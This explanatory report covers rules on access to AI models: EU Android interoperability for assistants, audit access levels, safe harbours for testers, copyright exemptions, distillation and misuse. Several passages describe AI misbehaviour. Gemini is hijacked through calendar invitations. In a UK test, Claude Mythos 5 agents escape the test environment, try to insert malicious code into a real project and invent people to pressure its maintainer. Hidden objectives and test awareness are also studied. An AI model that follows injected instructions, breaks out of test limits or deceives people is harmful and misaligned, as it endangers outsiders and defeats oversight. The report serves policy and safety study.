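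The Wolters Kluwer commentary calls this a blatant contradiction. Of two possible explanations, it favours the one in which the Commission regards AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a reasonable view. An engineer can list everything that a headphone can do when it connects automatically to a phone, but Apple argued that such a list is impossible for an AI agent. The Gemini studies are good evidence for this difference.

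The hijacking attacks are weaker evidence for putting Google in charge of certification than for certification itself. Researchers hijacked Google's own assistant, and Google has a commercial reason to approve competitors slowly. Even if the special risk of agents justifies certification, someone else could run it, as in the European scheme for mechanics, where the carmaker does not choose who gets a certificate. Google knows more than an outside certifier about how Android works and about attacks across many phones. It could supply that knowledge as evidence without also appointing the appeal body.

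The distinction between integrity and security may also matter in court. A hijacked assistant that changes the phone's settings arguably threatens the operating system's integrity, but one that forwards private emails leaves the system working normally. On the reading in the Apple decision, it is less clear which exception would cover the second case. When the commentary appeared on 22 July, the Commission had released the measures but not its full reasoning.

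### How the Commission will check on Google

The final decision makes compliance harder for outsiders to monitor. The draft required Google to open an API through which developers could add the sound of their own wake word, but the decision requires only that they be able to do so. Wolters Kluwer objects that anyone can test a documented API, whereas a regulator would have to test how the phone behaves to check compliance with a vaguer duty. Competitors will also have less material for complaints because there will be fewer public reports.

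These changes affect security too. Independent researchers can examine a documented interface more easily, which was the campaigners' argument for opening car systems. But a looser duty lets Google choose a safer design than the one in the draft, for instance by giving an assistant only the calendar entries it needs instead of the whole calendar. If Google publishes little, outsiders will find it hard to judge how it uses that freedom. For the next two years, Google must report regularly to the Commission, which can demand public versions of the reports.

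### The competition case

Scott Morton based this analysis on the April draft and wrote mainly about competition. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone has little chance of reaching them. Rivals can already offer ordinary apps, but only Gemini can do the most useful things. Scott Morton fears that AI services will end up like internet search, where a US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google's conduct included paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on Apple devices. Rivals without users cannot learn from how people use their products, so they fall further behind, and by the time a court rules it may be too late to restore competition.

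Scott Morton acknowledges that AI assistants face more competition now than search engines did at that stage, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, so it is uncertain whether the market will tip towards one company. The argument for acting early is that waiting could be a mistake, since enforcers spent more than a decade on Google's search business with little success.

Scott Morton argues that Apple's privacy objection fails because users are asking for assistants that can read their email, Apple is already letting Google's AI serve iPhone users, and a platform can set standards for outsiders. Users' wishes answer the complaint that assistants see private data, but not the risk of hijacking, because nobody who asks for an assistant wants one that follows a stranger's instructions. Standards for outsiders could help with that, and the paper accepts criteria that limit access to companies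 that behave responsibly. The competition case therefore doesn't require admitting everyone, but it does require fair criteria, since a certificate that arrives a year late could deprive a new company of its chance to win users.

### What companies may do instead

Apple has chosen to withhold its new AI-based Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU. In an announcement on 8 June 2026, which Scott Morton cites, it blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay. The Commission had reportedly told Apple that it could offer the new Siri in Europe if it also opened iOS to other assistants. Subaru and Kia responded similarly to the Massachusetts car law by switching off wireless services in new cars there. European iPhone users avoid the risks of a deeply integrated assistant but lose its benefits, and rivals still have no access. Scott Morton expects Apple will not want to wait long, because it could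 lose customers to Android phones that offer a choice of good assistants.

Google could try something similar by removing Gemini's special access in Europe, though Daring Fireball doubts that the decision permits this. The blog thinks it more likely that Google will build everything and no major assistant will use it, because the work of supporting it would be useful only on Android in the EU. It cites iPhone browsers as a precedent. Apple built a way for other companies to use their own browser engines in the EU, and none has released one. If the same happened on Android, attackers would have new interfaces to study and users would have no more choice than before. But assistants are worth more to companies than browser engines, and nobody will know how many companies want the access until applications open in May.

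When Google adds new functions to any of the 11 features, it must also give them to rivals as soon as its own services get them. For example, it could not test a new form of screen automation on Gemini's European users for six months before giving rivals access. This gives Google a reason to test more carefully before release, and another reason to release later in Europe than elsewhere.

Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert. Oliver Bethell of Google said the appeal was partly against changes that would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also maintains that Android is already open. The Commission has not accused Google of a breach, and proceedings of this kind cannot lead to fines, according to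 the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The measures are still binding, however, and the deadlines stand during the case unless the judges order otherwise.

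## Whether access rules produce independent testing of AI models

The researchers who hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations attacked it as ordinary users, without help from any access law. Much independent testing of AI models is done through ordinary accounts, and repair and interoperability laws offer testers little beyond that. The Android decision lets rivals build products on Gemini Nano's answers, but it does not address provoking the model into misbehaving and publishing the results.

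Much of a safety tester's job is trying to make models misbehave. A tester who asks a model how to make a poison, to check that it refuses, looks to the company like a customer who wants to make one. The company can close the account, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit. A car's owner can keep testing it after a dispute with the maker, but a tester who loses an API account can no longer test the model. For openness to lead to scrutiny of AI models, testers need permission to probe them, some protection from the companies that run them and, for certain questions, access to the models' internals.

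### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why only asking a model questions can mislead an auditor. Black-box access, such as ordinary API use, shows the auditor only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters (weights) and the calculations behind its answers. An auditor may also get records from outside the model, such as training data, code and the company's own test results.

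A black-box auditor looks for failures largely by trial and error. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a question would push the model towards a bad answer, and can retrain a copy to see whether it still has an ability that it normally refuses to use. This difference matters most when an audit finds nothing, because a weak search can miss failures that exist. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of long tasks, a tester who runs 40 of them has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.99⁴⁰).

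*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Documents describe what a company did, whereas an auditor with access to a live model can ask it new questions and easily repeat them. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of stronger forms of access. The paper assumes that the model's answers accurately reflect how it behaves in practice. This assumption has become less safe because some models now conclude partway through a task that they are in a simulation, which may affect their behavior.

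In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a direct comparison of access levels. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to score well with the software that graded its answers, even where that software rewarded odd things. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one with only API access failed. A single API-only team is a tiny sample, and the training data contained documents about what the grader rewarded, which made searching the data unusually fruitful. Still, the result is what Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

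*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A model treated this way may answer like one that never had the knowledge, but only 16 steps of retraining undid the leading methods. Without the weights or a way to retrain the model, an outside tester could easily conclude that the model lacks knowledge it still has.

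Companies can give testers a level of access between the ordinary API and the weights by switching off a model's filters, the separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. With an ordinary account, a tester who gets no answer may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange. With the filters off, the tester learns what the model can do for an attacker who gets past them, but not how dangerous the public version is, since that version still has its filters.

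| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | How the product answers the questions the tester thought to ask | Whether the model or a filter prevented a bad answer | Little beyond what any customer could do |
| API use with safeguards relaxed | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How well the public version's filters work | A thief with the tester's login, or the model's own actions during a test |
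| Weights | Abilities that training has suppressed, and sometimes hidden aims | Where a behaviour came from | A stolen copy that the company cannot recall |
| Training records and logs | Where a behaviour came from, and what the model has already done | How the model would handle a new situation | Leaks of trade secrets or personal data |

Testers with the access listed lower in the table still need the access listed at the top, because weights and records do not show how the finished product behaves with customers.

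The prospect of outside review can make a company check its own records more thoroughly, even before an outsider reads them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is only one example, and Anthropic itself reported it.

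### Protection from account bans and lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues (2024), drawing on their own experience of testing AI systems, reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service and enforcement, which exist to deter misuse, also discourage honest testers. Some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they tested a model or published what they found.

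Longpre and colleagues proposed that the major AI developers commit to a legal safe harbour, protecting good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, protecting it from account suspensions. They considered the researcher access programmes that some companies already ran a poor substitute, because these programmes reached too few kinds of researcher, had too little funding and were not independent of the companies' interests.

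One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, much as outside bodies do in the European scheme for mechanics. This would work less well for an unaffiliated tester who finds a flaw by accident, because the tester, unlike a locksmith taking a job that involves security codes, would not know to seek approval in advance.

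*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with safe-harbour terms at each company, and a shared channel for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared channel matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others, and many firms build products on the same model, so a tester who tells only one company may leave the rest exposed.

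Software companies have long had policies for receiving reports of security flaws, but these generally exclude other flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Someone may therefore have no protected way to report that a model gives worse medical advice to women, though they would have one for reporting that it leaks passwords. Companies have opened some channels for reporting particular dangers. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on dangerous biology, but the company chose who could take part and required confidentiality.

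### What AI laws require

The EU has gone further, with rules written specifically for AI models. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through deliberate attacks, but does not require outside evaluators. The European Commission may also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access through the API or by other means, including to source code. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

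The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. They also agreed to give some evaluators free access after release, including to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards.

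The code also includes a protection close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing users' data. A company may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

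The protection covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so it has the weakness that Longpre and colleagues saw in access programmes. It does not cover a doctoral student who opens an ordinary account and starts probing. The code also does not specify how many evaluators are enough. Even so, it is the clearest case of a rule that gives outsiders the level of access in the middle row, with safeguards relaxed. It does so because its drafters were writing about testing. No duty to share parts, data or operating-system functions includes a similar provision.

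American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by saying that none were. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, goes further and requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety framework largely from documents, without attacking the model, so an audit duty does not guarantee testing that finds new failures.

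Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that the bills regulate large developers and create no new offence for researchers, but that none contains a safe harbour for people who use an advanced model in authorised security work, such as a consultant hired by a hospital to look for security flaws in its network.

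Disclose.io fears that the laws will affect that consultant indirectly. They require developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out, and some of the bills also cover attacks that a model merely assists. Only very large harms count, which California's law and those modelled on it define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer can't know in advance which request could lead to harm on that scale, so it reduces the risk by making the model refuse requests that look like hacking. Disclose.io calls this an inference and adds that the companies refused such requests before the laws existed. But a company now has a legal reason to refuse a doubtful request and, in most cases, no legal reason to check whether the person has permission.

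Connecticut's law handles this better because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an authorised test falls outside the risk that developers must plan for. Other states could copy the definition with almost no loss of security, because an attacker by definition lacks authorisation. The definition would not stop a developer from treating the consultant as an attacker, but a safe harbour would.

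### The refused copyright exemption

Before these laws existed, American researchers sought protection in copyright law. In 2024 they failed to get a Section 1201 exemption that would have covered failures that are not security flaws. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group for security research, supported them in a letter to the Copyright Office that August. It argued that the many signatories of an open letter on AI testing showed how widely researchers felt the lack of legal protection.

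NTIA, the US agency that advises the President on telecommunications and that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported the researchers. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office as Register of Copyrights, recommended refusal, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Register found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms. She also thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the refusal was not a judgement on the research and that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

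HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a second ground, that the researchers had not shown that Section 1201 significantly deterred them. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in the final rule that an exemption needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the case for it must be more likely right than wrong. This standard was hard for the researchers to meet because someone who fears losing an account has little reason to work out whether copyright law would also be a problem, and research that nobody attempted leaves no record.

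The refusal was nonetheless reasonable under copyright law, since a tester who types questions into a model is not usually bypassing a digital lock. The Copyright Office accepted this, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed it because researchers can now cite the Office's view that common AI testing techniques alone do not violate Section 1201. Alger cautioned in Security Magazine that other techniques might still violate it. For instance, a researcher who broke encryption to extract a model from a device would have a weaker defence.

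The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), part of the review now under way, lists 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. The Office intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair, which must go through the full process again. The security research exemption would therefore run until October 2030, but it would still cover only security flaws. Requests for new or wider exemptions fall into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, describes six, covering captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair, none of which concerns AI testing. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence.

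Gayed reports that the same notice confirms that academic researchers at non-profit institutions may, within limits, bypass locks on copyrighted works to compile training data for AI models. American copyright law thus gives universities clearer permission to bypass locks to collect training data than to test whether someone else's model is fair.

### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, can test models with some safeguards switched off, which most independent testers cannot do. No British access law requires developers to allow this, so the arrangement depends on their consent. In July 2026 it produced one of the most informative outside tests of an AI model so far, and also put people outside the test at risk.

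UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on, partly so the agents could download tools, and the models' cybersecurity filters were off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

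In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on one person's vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it did so while trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by the intended route. The faulty prompt is only a partial explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where the instructions were sound.

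Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run out of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent of one another, so these percentages don't reliably measure how often each model misbehaves. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A single agent's conduct may therefore have led to several of the nine runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

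The testers learned more from the follow-up than from the incident itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

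An ordinary API customer could have discovered little of this, because the behaviour appeared over long tasks with the filters off, and explaining it depended on reading the model's reasoning. The researchers recommend that other testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Otherwise, a model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one could pass its safety tests.

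UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in its replays, but also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests rather than better conduct. Access to weights might help researchers separate the two, if they could find and suppress the model's internal representation of being tested.

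### Who carried the risk

The car researchers of 2011 tested cars they had bought and mostly put only themselves and their equipment at risk. The AISI test put a software maintainer and other internet users at risk, and they had never agreed to take part. A safe harbour would not have helped them. Anthropic can promise not to sue a tester, but it cannot waive the rights of someone whose project its model attacked. The EU code's protection for evaluators has the same limit.

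Makers could cite the AISI case as an argument against giving outsiders models with relaxed safeguards, but it supports that argument only partly, because the danger did not come from the testers being outsiders. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer happened in its own cybersecurity testing. One partner had built test environments with a mistake that connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had meant the models to be offline, while AISI had left the connection on deliberately. In both cases the safeguards were off and the containment was too weak for what the model could do.

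The number of testers still matters, because every extra laboratory that runs a powerful model without its filters has to contain it properly. AISI is better equipped to do this than most. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. A university group with no security team might have learned of the attack from its victims.

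AISI has since begun requiring testers to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber tests. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. A law that required companies to admit outside testers could impose the same testing conditions on those testers and on the companies' own staff. These conditions would make tests somewhat less realistic, because testers cannot see what an agent would do online if it has no internet access.

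Publication is another worthwhile condition of access. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. In October, Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as the institute's follow-up. Users of other companies' models learned from these publications that the problem was not confined to Claude. If a company's contract had kept the results confidential, as some bounty programmes do, the test would have put the maintainer at the same risk without informing the public.

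## Whether AI companies should have to open their models and data

Most people who use an AI company's API are building the model into a product, such as a legal search tool or a program that writes code, rather than testing it. Some of those products compete with the model's maker, which chooses whom to serve. A firm whose product depends on one model is in much the same position as a garage that depends on a carmaker's software, except that the law often requires the carmaker to share that software with the garage.

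### How companies limit access

Contract terms are the most common limit on how customers can use AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Two months later it cut off OpenAI too, saying that OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tool in breach of the terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, and OpenAI pointed out that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

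Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad for national security reasons, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Companies vet customers for models that are especially good at finding software flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic released one such model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to vetted cyber defenders and key infrastructure providers, according to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

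Governments can also cut customers off. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. The company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

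Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 18 days along with everyone else, partly because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A company that knows who its customers are can suspend access for fewer of them, but it then holds more of their personal information.

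### Copying a model through its answers

The main security reason for these limits is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model learns to respond similarly, without its developer needing the strong model's parameters. Companies often distil their own models into cheaper versions. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). AI companies object to rivals doing it without permission.

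API access differs from repair access because any customer could be using a model's answers to train another model to copy it, a practice called distillation. A mechanic cannot build a new car with a diagnostic tool, but each answer from a model contains a little of the capability the company sells.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

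| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

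Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. An automated coding tool could plausibly make that many requests in a day, so a company that checked accounts one at a time might see nothing wrong.

Checking who opens an account would not stop all distillation either. SenseTime, another of the seven, trained on conversations bought from data vendors, which had collected them from users of other companies' apps. Those users may have been ordinary customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers distillation from bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

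In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

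Nearly all the published evidence comes from the American companies and the US government. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic says fewer exchanges produced a significant improvement in its own research, but it gives no figures.

Copying a model harms the company that paid to develop it. Anthropic argues that copying also endangers the public, because the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that distilling a model, or training it on another model's conversations, can give it dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those conversations contain little about either. The danger depends on whether the company doing the copying trains its own model to refuse dangerous requests.

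Anthropic's account of Zhipu is better evidence that safeguards work. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public.

### Misuse

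The September report also describes criminals and spies using Claude. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Carmakers fear that criminals could misuse a mechanic's stolen login in the same way.

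These cases happened while Anthropic's limits were in force, so they are stronger evidence that criminals want access than that limits keep them out. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. The only misuse that involved its Fable or Mythos models was one case of distillation.

One Claude account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Claude helped one of them draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which could have helped people develop either treatments or weapons. The case led Anthropic to conclude that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in such research, and that it should offer its models' strongest biology abilities only to vetted users.

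### What the limits cost

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter defending distillation. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the AI platform Hugging Face also signed it. According to Caixin Global (2026), they wanted lawmakers to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules instead of broad restrictions. The signatories had commercial interests in the issue. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and the following month Meta released a model that it said it had trained with distillation.

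A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. Without a clear law, the company selling access decides what counts as copying and imposes the penalty. Terms that forbid competing models also go further than security requires, because they apply to a start-up training its own small model as well as to a company running thousands of fake accounts. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it cited a breach of terms rather than a danger to the public.

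Bans can also cut off honest customers. As a made-up example, suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one in every thousand honest ones. The company would ban 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 10,000 honest ones, so about three in ten bans would be mistakes. A customer banned by mistake needs a quick appeal to someone outside the team that imposed the ban.

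The three US agencies advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copies are worth less. This is harder to appeal against, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The danger is greater for independent testers, who may send thousands of similar questions and so resemble distillers. They would notice an outright refusal, but subtly altered answers could lead them to publish false findings about a model.

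Vetting could also favour large companies. A small firm that makes diagnostic tools for independent garages would benefit from a model that could find flaws in its software before thieves did, but a carmaker seems more likely to qualify as a key infrastructure provider. If carmakers could test their products with the strongest models and independent toolmakers could not, the independents' tools would probably be less secure, and carmakers could cite that as a reason to shut them out. This is a prediction, not a documented case. Small toolmakers can use Fable, but Anthropic acknowledges that many users find its safeguards too broad.

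### Google's search data

The EU has already combined mandatory sharing with strict vetting, though for search data rather than an AI model. On 16 July 2026, the day of the Android decision, it also specified how Google must share this data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. Chatbots need a search system to find current information, and Google learns from far more searches than its rivals do.

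Google had offered search data since 2024, but its privacy method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Only one company licensed the data, and it bought a small sample, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Under the new rules, Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw and in what order, and what they clicked. It does not have to share its algorithms or the web addresses behind advertisements.

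If someone in Antwerp searches for a knee surgeon and later for their own unusual surname and "bankruptcy", Google must remove account details, internet addresses and the exact time before sharing the records. It must also leave out the surname search unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for that name in the past 13 months. The surgeon search keeps its region, language and device type only if at least 1,000 signed-in users shared all three that day. Otherwise Google replaces the region with the country, and deletes the record if the group is still too small. The recipient cannot tell that one person made both searches, because Google may link only closely related queries, and at most three of them.

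The Commission estimates that the 50-user rule removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries. Google's own rule removed far more because it required 30 people to have typed exactly the same words.

Google must start sharing data in January 2027. To receive it, a company must have run a search service in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. It must also have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google may turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious security risks. An independent auditor must approve a recipient's safeguards before it gets any data, check them again within six months, and then check them at least once a year. The European Commission can order extra audits. Google may charge roughly its cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return.

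Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not try to identify anyone. They also may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or systematically reproduce Google's results. This last rule resembles AI companies' terms against distillation, and it shows that a regulator can require access and still forbid copying.

Kent Walker of Google objected that the decision would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation or users' consent, PPC Land reported. Google had said in April that its security team linked queries in the draft dataset to named users in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, tested for at least two months and picked unusual queries. The final rules are stricter than the draft, which required a group of only 50 for region, language and device type.

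Two outside experts hired by the Commission tried to link separate searches by the same person. For queries on similar topics, in a group of 1,000, the chance of success was as low as 10%, and for unrelated queries it was close to guessing. For very similar queries in a group of 5,000 it was about 50%. The experts' report had mistakenly given this last figure as 20%, and Google found the error. These results make it unlikely that a recipient could build profiles of many people, but they do not rule out identifying someone who types a revealing query. Both sides had a stake in the testing, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to the Commission's public consultation. The Commission can reopen the decision if new evidence shows that the anonymisation is too weak.

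### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the API that connects businesses to WhatsApp users. Until the ban took effect in January 2026, people could message assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Afterwards only Meta's own assistant remained. A Spanish company, the French start-up Agentik and the developer of Poke had complained to the EU, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

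In March Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 9 June the EU ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days and keep it until the investigation ends, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

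Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping the assistants out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

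The security risk is much smaller on WhatsApp than on Android. An assistant on WhatsApp works like any other business account. It sees the messages people send it but cannot read their other chats or operate their phones. A dishonest company could misuse what people tell its assistant, but a dishonest shop could do the same with its customers' messages, and Meta already sets terms for businesses. Equal access to WhatsApp therefore needs little extra vetting.

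### Serving all comers and vetting them

A duty to serve everyone could allow vetting if it required companies to apply the same published conditions to every applicant. The search-data decision works this way, but its method would need changes for model APIs. Annual audits make sense for a few search companies with at least 50,000 users each, but not for a student who spends ten dollars a month.

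One option is to match the checks to the risk. An AI company could sell ordinary access to anyone who identifies themselves and pays, and close an account only for a stated reason that the customer can challenge. For models like Mythos, an outside body could certify applicants, as the European scheme does for mechanics who need anti-theft data. A small toolmaker could then qualify by showing competence and good security, without having to show that it is important to national infrastructure. The company could still suspend an account immediately during an attack, since an attacker may finish copying the model before an investigation ends.

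Complaining about the June order, Anthropic said that the government had given no specific details and that any power to block a model should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Customers could reasonably ask for the same before a company cuts them off.

Under such a duty, distillers would use any appeal process to delay bans and learn how they were detected. The company would need to keep some of its detection methods secret, so an independent reviewer might have to examine evidence that the customer could not see.

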